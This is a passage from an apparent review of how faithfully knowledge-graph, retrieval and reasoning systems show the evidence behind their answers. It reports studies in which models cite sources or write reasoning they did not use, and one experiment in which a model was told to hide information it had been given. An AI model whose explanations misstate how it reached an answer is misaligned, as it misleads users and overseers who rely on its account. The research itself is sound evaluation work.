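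The comparison with drugs is weaker for systems that answer open-ended questions. A drug has a list of approved uses, and researchers could have tested each of Ahab's 23 question templates separately. A multimodal language model accepts any question about any picture, so a high score on one question set doesn't show which other questions it can answer correctly.

Testing has limits, but a visible path can help make up for them only if it is faithful. If the pneumonia model had come with a plausible paragraph about cloudy patches in the lungs, the paragraph would have hidden the model's reliance on the X-ray machine. Cinà and colleagues suggest that explanations could help developers discard implausible models before an expensive trial. That also requires faithful explanations, and the kidney example shows that an implausible pattern is not always a fault.

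### Contesting a single answer

A patient who knows that a system is right 95% of the time still doesn't know whether their own case is among the other 5%. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* says that a system's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its result, but isn't enough to justify acting on it.

According to Cinà and colleagues, an explanation lets a doctor question one prediction without rejecting the whole system. If the explanation shows that the model treated a laboratory result as harmless, a doctor who finds that result worrying has a specific reason to doubt the prediction. They think this works best with medical records, where each entry has a clear meaning. When an explanation highlights a kidney in a scan, nobody can be sure that the network recognised it as a kidney.

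The doctor's objection counts against the prediction only if the explanation is faithful. If the model never used the laboratory result, the doctor has found a fault only in the explanation. But a reader can challenge a claim without knowing what produced it. StaR-KVQA's statement that the ship in the photograph sank near the Falklands was worth checking even though the model may have reached "atlantic" some other way. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that explanations which only approximate a model's reasoning can still help doctors understand the model's behaviour and justify their decisions.

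*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) grants that, if only medical outcomes matter, an opaque AI is no worse than a drug whose mechanism is unknown. But it objects that respecting patients as autonomous people requires giving them reasons for their treatment. A doctor who has independent grounds for a treatment can give those, however the program reached its output. If the output is the only ground, an explanation that misdescribes how the program reached it would give the patient a false account of the decision. Blackman and Veerapen think critics often overlook cases where the doctor has independent grounds, because they write as if using an opaque system meant letting it decide alone.

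### Finding the fact to correct

When an answer is wrong, a test score doesn't show what to change. When MYCIN replied "You said so", the doctor could check a particular entry for a typing mistake. In Think-on-Graph, people could trace an outdated answer along its path to the outdated triple. The developers of a system without a path can train it on more examples and test it again, but they may not learn what caused the error or what else the training changed.

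This reply depends more on faithfulness than the other two. A true statement can help a reader judge an answer even if the system didn't use it to produce that answer, but correcting a false statement the system didn't use won't change the answer. Even when the path is faithful, the developer has to rerun the system after the correction, because another path may lead to the same wrong answer.

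## Whether the path shown is the one that produced the answer

Researchers test whether a system used the evidence it displays by altering or deleting that evidence, running the system again and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

### Three ways to edit the evidence

Suppose a system answers "zoology" when someone asks which science studies the animal in the giraffe photograph, and displays the chain from giraffe to zoology. An experimenter could make any of these edits:

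| Edit | Result if the chain produced the answer | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a link | The answer changes | It may stay the same because a second path, or the model's memory, also leads to it |
| Delete everything except the chain | The answer stays the same | It may stay the same because the model remembers it |
| Replace a link so that the chain ends at botany | The answer becomes "botany" | The model may reject a link that contradicts what it learned in training |

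An answer of "botany" would be the most telling result, because little except the edited link could lead to it. Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced Texas with California in the model's internal representations, and the model wrote "Sacramento". An answer of "botany" would show that the evidence can control the answer, but not that it did so before the edit, when the model may have answered "zoology" from memory.

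Neural systems can also give different answers when nothing has changed, and any deletion may disrupt a search. A good experiment therefore includes a rerun without the edit, or an edit of the same size elsewhere.

### A graph with every link altered

In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) altered an entire knowledge graph. The models they tested answered multiple-choice questions and, like KRISP, combined a text network with a graph network. The graph network processed the part of ConceptNet that contained the question's concepts and gave each path an attention weight. The path with the highest weight served as the explanation.

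They trained each model on the true graph, froze its weights, altered every link in the graph and ran the test questions again. Some alterations were simple, such as swapping relations between links or giving each link the least plausible relation. For another, they trained a program to choose false relations that would do as little harm as possible to the model's accuracy. These are the results for one of their two models, MHGRN:

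| Graph at test time | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| True graph | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Relations replaced by the trained program | 67.7% | 55.5% |
| Relations swapped at random | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Least plausible relations | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| Links rewired to other entities | 67.0% | 52.2% |
| All but 10 links deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Graph network's output replaced with zeros | 66.4% | 54.0% |
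| Text-only model | 62.0% | 53.4% |

On OpenBookQA, the model did almost as well with ten links as with all of ConceptNet, which means few of its right answers can have needed the displayed paths. When the graph network's output was replaced with zeros, the model kept 4.4 points of its 6-point lead over the text-only model. Most of that lead therefore seems to have come from training with a graph, as Marino and colleagues suspected for KRISP, rather than from facts the model used at test time.

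On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, all the simple alterations removed the benefit of the graph, so the model had been using something in the true links. The trained program's alterations kept a little over half the benefit, but the program was searching for false relations that preserved the model's performance. Its result shows that a graph altered in this way can still help the model, but not that ordinary errors in a graph are harmless. Raman and colleagues also found that ConceptNet contains some wrong relations, which the alterations occasionally corrected.

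These accuracy figures cover whole question sets, so they don't show how many individual answers changed. A model could keep the same score while getting different questions right.

Raman and colleagues also had three people rate the highest-weighted paths for 30 sampled questions that the model had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the true graph scored about 0.36 for making sense and about 0.1 for being relevant to the question and answer. Paths from the altered graph scored much the same, except that those for OpenBookQA scored lower for making sense (0.20). In one of the better examples, the question was what type of cards James chose instead of printed ones, and the path was *print → antonym → handwritten*. The altered version was *print → not desires → handwritten*.

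The raters agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. They also rated a path for every answer choice, including the wrong ones, which may have lowered the scores. The ratings are therefore weaker evidence than the accuracy figures, but they do not support the idea that attention picks out paths people would accept as reasons.

### What a search agent cites and what it needs

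Newer systems let a language model explore the graph and choose its own citations. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested an agent that could search a graph of 1,815 entities, list an entity's neighbours and read the text attached to it. They began with 30 questions and dropped the five that the language model could answer without the graph, so each of the remaining 25 counts for four percentage points.

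The agent visited about 12 entities per question and cited about two. Terrenzi and colleagues then edited the graph separately for each question and reran the agent. They did the same with an "evidence-first" version, which had to submit its citations and have them validated before answering.

| Graph on the second run | Ordinary agent | Evidence-first agent |
|---|---|---|
| No edit (first run) | 19 of 25 (76%) | 20 of 25 (80%) |
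| Without the cited entities | 9 (36%) | 8 (32%) |
| Without a random selection of the same size | 21 (84%) | 19 (76%) |
| Only the cited entities | 17 (68%) | 7 (28%) |
| All entities, but text only for the cited ones | 18 (72%) | 15 (60%) |
| Without the visited but uncited entities | 17 (68%) | 17 (68%) |

With the cited entities deleted, the ordinary agent missed 13 of the 19 questions it had answered correctly, although it got three others right that it had missed before. The random deletions caused no such drop, so the citations clearly pointed to something the agent needed. But the agent could sometimes find the answer without them, since it still got nine questions right.

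The cited entities were much less sufficient for the evidence-first agent than for the ordinary one, although both cited about two per question. Terrenzi and colleagues attribute the lost answers to missing context, because an agent uses uncited entities and their links to navigate the graph. Restoring the graph while hiding the uncited text recovered some of the loss, which supports this explanation. The evidence-first rule may also have stopped an agent from answering when it couldn't get its citations accepted, in which case the lost answers would reflect the rule more than the citations.

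With 25 questions, chance is unlikely to explain the larger drops but could easily explain the smaller ones. The ordinary agent got two fewer answers right when the visited but uncited entities were removed, and two more right when random entities were removed. Terrenzi and colleagues take the first result as evidence that uncited entities matter. They may well be right, but the experiment is too small to establish this, and they list its size among their limitations.

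### Graphs that contradict the model's memory

When evidence is deleted from the graph, the model can still answer from what it learned in training. *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro's master's thesis from Milan (2026), instead made the graph conflict with what the model had probably learned. Dell'Oro tested Think-on-Graph, Reasoning on Graphs and Graph-Constrained Reasoning, the three methods in which a language model gives the final answer and can depart from the path.

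Dell'Oro took 1,462 questions from WebQSP and replaced the right answer wherever it appeared in the graph for that question. Slight alterations shifted a year by three, and comical ones shifted it by 100. A language model made up false names and places to match each level. The final version replaced names with meaningless eight-character strings. No model could have remembered such a string as the answer, so any answer containing one must have come from the graph.

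With GPT-4.1-nano giving the final answers, the results were as follows:

| Version of the graph | Graph-Constrained Reasoning: altered answer | Real answer | Reasoning on Graphs: altered answer | Real answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| Meaningless strings | 24% | 21% | 7% | 35% |

The remaining answers matched neither. On the unaltered graph, the two methods scored 87% and 80%. Think-on-Graph produced no path in 77% of the runs with this model, so the thesis provides little evidence about that method.

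Some of these failures happened because the system never found the right path. But in 70 to 86% of the errors on altered graphs, the model had been given at least one path to the altered answer. The failure was usually in the last step, where a language model reads the paths and writes the answer. Dell'Oro also found that, on questions the model could answer correctly without a graph, it followed an available path to a readable altered answer 59 to 72% of the time with Graph-Constrained Reasoning and 46 to 57% with Reasoning on Graphs.

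An altered answer is good evidence that the graph had an effect. A real answer is harder to interpret, because the model might sensibly use the graph except where it recognises a claim as false. The prompts also told the model to rely on the supplied information, so it might follow the graph less often without that instruction.

The scoring also missed valid answers. Dell'Oro checked 100 answers that the model gave without a graph and that were marked wrong, and found that 44 were valid but missing from the answer key or worded differently from it. Some of the answers that matched neither version were therefore probably real answers too, so the model may have relied on its memory more often than the table suggests.

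### Counting the answers that came from the graph

A cheaper method is to look up in the log which part of the system produced each answer. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, define a Knowledge-Grounded Rate, which gives answer $i$ a weight $w_i$ and averages over $N$ answers:

$$\text{KGR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i$$

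The weight is 1 if a query on the graph returned the answer, 0.5 if the graph supplied candidates and the language model chose among them, and 0 if the model answered from memory.

The middle category covers a common shortcut. One of the paper's examples asks which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. A system might find the directors in the graph but decide from memory which are American, and so wrongly include Tom Hooper, who is British. The paper's new method, CCoR, looks up nationality with a second query.

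On Complex WebQuestions with GPT-4.1-mini, the rate was 30.3% for Think-on-Graph, 37.1% for the related method PoG and 69.1% for CCoR. On WebQSP, it was 63.3% for PoG and 90.4% for CCoR. When the same language model reasoned in writing without a graph, its rate was zero by definition, but its answers still scored 46.4 out of 100 for accuracy on WebQSP. Accuracy alone would therefore not have shown that it used no graph.

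When a query returned the answer, the label is reliable, because the answer had to be whatever the query found. Counting mixed cases as half is harder to justify, because a rate of 50% could mean that the model chose among the graph's candidates every time, or that it took half its answers from queries and half from memory. In mixed cases, the label also shows only that the model received facts from the graph, and nobody altered those facts to see whether the answers would change.

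A high rate doesn't show that the query was the right one either. In *The Path Matters*, Hernandez, Diaz and colleagues (2026) had small language models choose one link at a time, with no separate answer-writing step. They scored the entity where each model stopped and how closely its route matched the one the question implied. The two scores sometimes favoured different models, so one model can reach more right answers than another while following the intended route less closely.

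### Deleting sources from a graph that an agent built

Language-model agents now build knowledge graphs as well as search them, often to use as their own memory. If a source turns out to be wrong, someone has to decide which of the facts derived from it to remove. With a database, they could decide this using provenance polynomials, which record how each fact was derived, but a language model keeps no such record for its conclusions.

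In *Keep Your Receipts*, Choudhary (2026) had Claude Sonnet build a graph from 300 abstracts of cancer research, 61 of which came from papers that had since been retracted. For each item it added, the model also listed alternative sets of evidence, each supposedly sufficient alone. If the list for an item is "paper A, or paper B" and a journal retracts paper A, then according to the list the item should stay in the graph.

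These lists are model-generated claims, so Choudhary tested them by deleting evidence. For each affected item, Choudhary gave the model only the remaining evidence and asked it five separate times whether it would still reach its earlier conclusion. The item counted as surviving if the model answered yes at least four times, and as lost if it answered yes at most once.

The lists were fairly accurate for merges, which are decisions that two names refer to the same thing. Their predictions agreed with the test 68% of the time after the real retractions, and 85% of the time after Choudhary deleted every fact that used an unsound relation. For summaries of several sentences, agreement was only 33% and 36%, and every error was a prediction that a summary should stay when the model would no longer have written it. The retractions affected only 7 summaries, and Choudhary's deletions only 25. Over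 ten further random deletions, the error rate on 109 summaries was 41%.

Much of the trouble arose because the system stored one list of evidence for a whole summary, so evidence for a single sentence was enough to keep the entire text. When the model listed evidence for each sentence instead, agreement rose to 100% and 88%. The sentences also shrank from about 16 words to about seven, which makes them easier to check but may make them less pleasant to read.

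Choudhary also measured how much a rebuilt graph varies by chance. Two graphs built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, while leaving out the 61 retracted abstracts accounted for only 6,248 differences. Most of the differences between the old graph and one rebuilt without those abstracts would therefore be random.

Choudhary acknowledges that the deletion test misses cases where the model can supply a deleted fact from memory. The model still reaches its conclusion, and the item counts as surviving although no remaining source supports it.

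### Citations that follow a few planted words

Citations in ordinary retrieval systems raise the same doubt, that the model may have answered from memory rather than from the source it cites. Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, and suspected that models choose sources by matching words. To test this, they added words from an answer to an unrelated passage and checked whether the model then cited that passage.

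Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model received five passages and had to end each sentence with one citation. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. On a second run, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still there.

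The citation moved in this way for 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and for 2.9% on a set that used other web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without planted words, a comparison that Wallat and colleagues had left out. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 79 to 90% of the reruns with the planted words and in all of them without, so planting slightly lowered the rate rather than raising it. The original test also counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, but 60 to 74% of the new model's answers contained those words even when nobody had planted them.

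The 57% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many citations are unfaithful. The new figures can't directly replace it, because Wallat and colleagues tested a much larger model.

Khan and Bhuyan's test cannot establish their conclusion that roughly one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. In those cases, the citation moved to a passage that by then contained part of the claim. This shows that word overlap can determine which passage a model cites, but it does not show which passage the model used for its first answer. A citation that stays in place may also be unfaithful, since a model could answer from memory and cite the correct article both times. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than one in seven.

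They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. On the first set of questions, the agents' citations moved 12.8 to 14.7% of the time, close to the original model's 14.0%. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, so it could have missed a small improvement.

Asking a model which source mattered is no better. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B several documents with each of 200 questions and asked which one, if removed, would change its decision most. They then removed the documents one at a time and measured the change in the probability of "yes". The model had named the document with the largest effect for only 26% of the questions. How bad that is depends on the number of documents per question, since a random choice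 among four would be right 25% of the time. Removing one document at a time also understates the importance of any document that another one duplicates.

### Altering the model's written reasoning

Researchers can edit a model's own reasoning in the same way, instead of training a new model without part of it as Wen and colleagues did for StaR-KVQA. *LIFT* (2025) gives a formula for the effect of a single step. If $\mathbf{r}$ is the written reasoning and $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ is the same text with step $i$ changed, the effect of that step on the answer $a$ to question $q$ is

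$$\log p(a \mid q, \mathbf{r}) - \log p(a \mid q, \mathbf{r}^{(i)})$$

Suppose a model gives "zoology" a probability of 0.90 after writing that the picture shows a giraffe. If changing "giraffe" to "oak tree" lowers the probability to 0.30, the step has a score of 1.10. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is 0.02.

A low score may mean that the model ignored the step, or that it noticed the mistake and corrected it. *RFEval* (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into models' responses and distinguished between these cases. A response could count as faithful if the model followed the flawed reasoning to a wrong answer or openly corrected it. It counted as unfaithful if the model silently moved to a different answer, because the text no longer accounted for that answer.

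Images give the model another source of information to fall back on. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reason with both text and visual information from the picture. The visual parts were often inaccurate even when the answer was right, and corrupting them hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. Liu and colleagues blame the training, which rewarded models for including visual information whether or not it was correct.

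A model that explains before it answers can still take its answer from the question and the image, not from the explanation. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), models had to write an explanation that mentioned only relevant objects, then answer in a separate turn with the explanation still in their input. The explanation could therefore affect the answer, unlike the reasons that GPT-3 wrote after PICa had answered.

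Some of this research uses "faithful" differently. *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) calls a step faithful if it describes the image correctly, and uses other models to judge each step. The paper notes that a model can reach a right answer through wrong descriptions, or describe the image correctly and still answer wrongly. This measures whether the descriptions are accurate, but an accurate description may have played no part in producing the answer.

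Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, looked for influences between reasoning steps that the written reasoning doesn't show. They worked out which earlier steps each step needs as support, then measured how much each step also depended on other earlier steps. If a model presents its third step as following from the first, but the second also makes the third more likely, the third has a hidden dependence on the second. In Qwen3-30B, one of the models they tested, hidden dependence made up 18 to 26% of all dependence between steps on three sets of problems.

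To check the measure, the researchers gave the model its own earlier answer, said that an expert thought it correct, and told the model not to mention having been given this information. On one set of math problems, the hidden share for the final answer rose from 2.9% to 6.2%. The hidden share had no consistent connection with whether answers were right, so accuracy wouldn't show which written reasoning to trust. The measure covers only dependence on earlier steps, so it would not count a fact the model recalled from its weights as hidden.

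### Explanations that help predict a model

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's explanations have some value, despite what the results so far might suggest. The study changed the case put to the model instead of the model's evidence or reasoning. If a model gives age as the reason for its answer that a patient probably has heart disease, an observer should be able to predict its answer for a similar but younger patient.

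They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them short descriptions of patients, employees or customers that called for a yes-or-no prediction. Other language models acted as the observers. Each observer saw the first answer and predicted the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

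If observers were right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the score would be 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%. Some of the shortfall from 100% was unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question cannot be predicted perfectly.

An explanation can be useful without describing how an answer came about, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the meaningless highlights. Mayne and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which is some evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But the substitutes still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it didn't require access to the process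 that produced the answer.

Between 5 and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled every observer into making the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Scores were lowest on these dilemmas, at 6.0% on average, and highest on predicting diabetes, at 42.8%.

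Explanations can be informative on average and still fail tests in which someone alters a step. An explanation may be correct that the model gives weight to age, even if the model didn't use the written reasoning about age to reach its answer. Mayne and colleagues note that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. Their cases contained only a few clearly labelled features, and explaining what mattered is probably harder with a photograph or a set of retrieved documents.

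### Edits to the answer and edits to the links

In each test that retrieved evidence from a graph, the evidence often affected the answer but didn't fully account for it. In Terrenzi and colleagues' experiment, most right answers depended on the cited entities, but about a third stayed right without them. In Dell'Oro's experiment, the model followed the altered graph in many, but not all, of the cases where it already knew the real answer.

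Neither experiment shows that the links in the middle of a path mattered. Dell'Oro changed only the answer at the end of a path, so a model could have given the altered answer by copying the name it found there. Some of the entities that Terrenzi and colleagues deleted may have been the answers themselves, in which case the agent would have failed whatever route it took.

Raman and colleagues gave the links false relations but left the entities in place. On CommonsenseQA, simple changes to the relations removed all of the graph's benefit, and changes made by a trained program removed a little under half. On OpenBookQA, neither kind of change made much difference. The models tested were far weaker than current ones, and neither result necessarily holds for a language model that reads its paths as text.

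## What a visible path costs and what people gain from it

One of Raman and colleagues' models answered OpenBookQA questions almost as well with only ten links left in the graph as it did with all of ConceptNet. A developer could reasonably ask whether the graph was worth keeping. That depends on how much accuracy the system loses by showing a path, how much time and money the path takes, and whether the people who see it make better decisions.

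### Why developers dropped the graph

Wen and colleagues collected published scores on OK-VQA:

| System | Where its outside knowledge came from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KRISP | Knowledge graphs | 38.9% |
| MCAN | No outside source | 44.7% |
| PICa | GPT-3's weights | 48.0% |
| KAT | GPT-3's weights and the knowledge graph Wikidata | 53.1% |
| MAIL | A small multimodal model's weights and ConceptNet | 56.7% |
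| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | Its own weights | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | Its own weights | 80.8% |

The smaller Qwen model, which used no graph, scored nearly twice as high as KRISP even before Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it for the task. A team choosing a design from this table would drop the graph. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since.

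But the table can't show how much the visible path itself lowered accuracy, because almost everything else changed too. Qwen learned from far more images and text than KRISP did. OK-VQA has been public since 2019, so later models may also have trained on some of its questions. KRISP itself has two scores, 38.9% in the table and 32.3% in Marino and colleagues' experiment with rewired links. The higher score probably reflects extra training on images. If so, that training added about three times as many points as the real links did in the rewiring experiment.

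Neighbouring rows also give mixed evidence on whether a graph helps. MCAN, which had no graph, beat KRISP, which had one. But KAT, which added Wikidata to GPT-3, beat PICa, which used GPT-3 without it. The systems in each pair differed in other ways too.

The gap was much smaller on FVQA. Narasimhan and Schwing's 2018 system answered 62.2% of the questions correctly by retrieving a fact, and the smaller Qwen model answered 71.6% correctly without retrieval. The best untuned model in Wen and colleagues' comparison, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reached 76.8%, close to the human score of 78.0%. Differences in scoring may explain part of the smaller gap, but it makes sense that a graph does better on FVQA, because volunteers wrote the questions from facts the graph contained. For OK-VQA, nobody had made sure that a graph contained the facts needed.

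### Taking out only the path

A better way to measure the drawbacks of a visible path is to remove the path from a system and change nothing else. *PAGE-RAG* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) did this with a system that answers questions about whole books. The system builds a graph of a book's people, events and ideas, and ties its nodes and links to the passages that support them. When a question seems to need paths from the graph, the system gives them to the language model along with passages from an ordinary text search.

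They tested it on Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* and Gabriel García Márquez's *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, with 182 questions that the books could answer and 24 that they could not. These are the results under the more lenient of their two marking schemes:

| Version | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.1% | 24 of 24 |
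| No paths or other hints from the graph's structure | 87.9% | 24 of 24 |
| Graph left as first extracted | 86.3% | 24 of 24 |
| No text search | 58.2% | 24 of 24 |
| No rule requiring sufficient evidence | 95.1% | 4 of 24 |

Including the path did not reduce accuracy here. Removing it lowered the score by 2.2 points, or four questions out of 182. Among the answerable questions for which the full system had used a path, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.7%, apparently a difference of three questions out of 68. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Removing the text search lowered accuracy by almost 32 points, so the passages mattered far more than the path.

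A poor graph may be worse than none. The version with the unrefined graph, which was full of duplicate and isolated entries, scored slightly below the version without paths. A separate system that searched only passages did a little better than PAGE-RAG on Baudrillard (93.6% against 92.6%) and worse on García Márquez (81.8% against 87.5%). Chen and colleagues think the graph helped more with the novel because its characters and events connect across distant chapters.

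The last row of the table shows the clearest trade-off. With evidence required, the system gave about nine fewer right answers but refused 20 more of the questions that the books couldn't answer. A developer who compared only the accuracy figures would choose the version that didn't require evidence, even though it made up answers to more of those questions.

### An agent that builds its path as it works

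Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained an agent to record its evidence while it analyses tables of data. Suppose that someone asks the agent how a company's sales are doing. Its record might contain this chain, with invented figures:

sales table → quarterly totals → growth = 0.123 → "Revenue grew 12.3%" → "Demand is recovering"

The agent writes code to do the arithmetic, and the system gets the first two links by working out from the code which values each result depends on. For the third link, the agent attaches a sentence to a computed value, and the system checks that the value exists. For the last, the agent names the claims it relies on and writes a reason. The final answer consists of claims chosen from the graph, and the system keeps everything that leads to them.

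The check on the third link is weak. The agent could attach "Revenue fell" to a growth of 0.123, and the system would accept it, though a reader could at least see which sentence was attached to which number.

Jin and colleagues measured overall performance on four sets of tasks. They also split each answer into claims and had a language model judge how many of them the agent's recorded evidence supported:

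| Agent | Overall score | Claims with support |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGraph, built on Qwen3-8B | 73.7 | 87.6% |
| VeriGraph, rewarded only for final answers | 65.4 | 76.5% |
| VeriGraph, without the reward stage | 70.4 | 85.3% |
| VeriGraph, without practice on whole tasks | 37.8 | 95.0% |
| Ordinary agent using Qwen3-8B | 62.4 | 59.5% |
| Ordinary agent using GPT-5.4 | 72.0 | 78.5% |
| Ordinary agent using Claude 4.5 Opus | 73.2 | 73.6% |

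VeriGraph did about as well as the best ordinary agent, which used a much larger model, and more of VeriGraph's claims had support. Jin and colleagues report a 14-point improvement in support over the agent that used Claude 4.5 Opus, but the improvement is 9 points over the agent that used GPT-5.4, which had the best-supported claims of the ordinary agents.

The comparison with the ordinary Qwen3-8B agent doesn't isolate the effect of the graph, because VeriGraph's model had about 36,000 extra training examples. The results don't include the same model with the same amount of training and no graph. The second row is more informative. When the rewards covered only the final answer, the agent did worse on both measures than when they also covered its code and inferences, and worse than with no reward stage. So rewarding good evidence didn't make the answers worse here.

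The agent in the fourth row had practised single steps but never a whole task. Its claims were the best supported of all, but it solved few of the problems, so a high support score does not mean that an agent can solve problems.

VeriGraph's research reports also averaged 3.31 for content, while those of commercial models that answered directly got 4.6 or more. Jin and colleagues attribute the gap to a judge that scores flowing prose higher than text assembled from a graph. They may be right, since ordinary agents' reports lost marks as well, but it is still a drawback if readers find the reports worse.

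### Triples compared with text

PAGE-RAG kept the original passages next to its graph. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, tested what happens without them. They gave every method the same documents and the same language model to write the answers, and had GPT-4o-mini extract the graphs from the text. With a small Llama model writing the answers, the scores were:

| What the model received | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG |
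|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Triples only | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 |
| Triples and the text they came from | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 |
| Passages found with the help of a graph (HippoRAG2) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 |

Most answers in Natural Questions need only one fact, while answers in the other two sets need several. The first two columns measure how closely an answer's words match the reference, and the third is the percentage of answers that are correct.

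A chain of triples is the form of evidence closest to Ahab's path, and using it here lowered scores by 26 to 35 points. Much of the loss came from gaps in the extracted graphs, which contained only about 66% of the correct answers to the Natural Questions and HotpotQA questions, so no search could have found the rest. In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) also found that the quality of the extracted triples was critical.

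Graphs that people maintain have gaps too. *QA2Explanation* (Shekarpour, Nadgeri and Singh, 2020) describes a system that could give the population of Germany but not of Canada, because the 2013 version of DBpedia had no triple for Canada's population.

HippoRAG2, in the fourth row, uses a graph more successfully. It finds entities related to the question and then fetches the passages connected to them. It beat plain passage search on both question sets that require several facts to answer. The difference was largest on questions about the order of events, where HippoRAG2 scored 49.9% and plain search scored 30.7%. But its evidence is a set of passages, so the reader has to work out how they fit together.

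Graph-based methods and passage search also succeed on different questions. On MultiHop-RAG, a second graph-based method was right on 13.6% of questions that passage search got wrong, and passage search was right on 11.6% that the graph method got wrong. Han and colleagues improved accuracy by giving the model both kinds of evidence, but this required two searches for every question.

### Building a graph and keeping it correct

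Han and colleagues took a little over two minutes to prepare the MultiHop-RAG documents for plain passage search. Extracting a graph of triples from the same documents took more than two hours, and searching the graph took about eight times as long as searching the passages. Another graph method, which fetched ready-made summaries of groups of related entities, was faster than passage search, so using a graph does not always slow the search.

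Much of the computation happens before anyone asks a question. For one set of long documents, HippoRAG2 processed 220.6 million tokens, 184.5 million of them to build the graph with a language model, while passage search processed 32.9 million. PAGE-RAG used 1.85 million tokens to build its graph of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. It then took about 16 seconds per question, within a second of the time taken by the system that only searched passages.

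Some graph systems also take little compute to query. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) gave a language model graph-based tools for difficult questions about Wikipedia. They report that the tools could halve the number of invented answers with a modest increase in tokens.

A better graph costs more to build. When Han and colleagues extracted the graph with GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, a larger Llama model's accuracy on MultiHop-RAG rose from 71.2% to 75.1%, compared with 65.8% without a graph. However, with the better graph the model correctly identified 81.1% of the questions that the documents couldn't answer, compared with 88.7% with the GPT-4o-mini graph and 91.4% without a graph.

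The facts then need checking. Nasir and colleagues compared 16 figures in their stock-market data with the companies' own documents. Four matched as recorded, and six matched after being rescaled by a factor of a million. The other six were full-year figures whose recorded source was a half-year report. A path ending at that report would have looked complete to anyone who didn't open the report. Nasir and colleagues chose which figures to check, so these counts don't show how often such errors occur.

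### Evidence that accuracy scores do not measure

A team can lose the evidence behind its system's answers without seeing any change in its test scores. Nasir and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Ahmad and Khan of systems that answer questions from a graph. When Ahmad and Khan removed the graph search, the answers scored as well as before on measures that count the words shared with a reference answer, but they could no longer be traced to any evidence. Across their tests, those scores were only weakly related to how well the graph supported an answer.

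Correctness scores have the same problem to a lesser degree. TahmasebiMoradi and colleagues' language model scored 77.1% after poor searches, not far below the 91.4% it scored when the search had found every entity in the question. Developers therefore can't use either kind of score to measure how useful a path is to a user, who may need it most when the answer is wrong.

### More agreement or better decisions

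Many studies ask whether an explanation makes people trust an answer. The invented figures below show why that isn't enough. Suppose that a system gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and that people decide which to accept:

| What people see | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 74 |
| A persuasive explanation | 72 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 |
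| A source that they check | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 |

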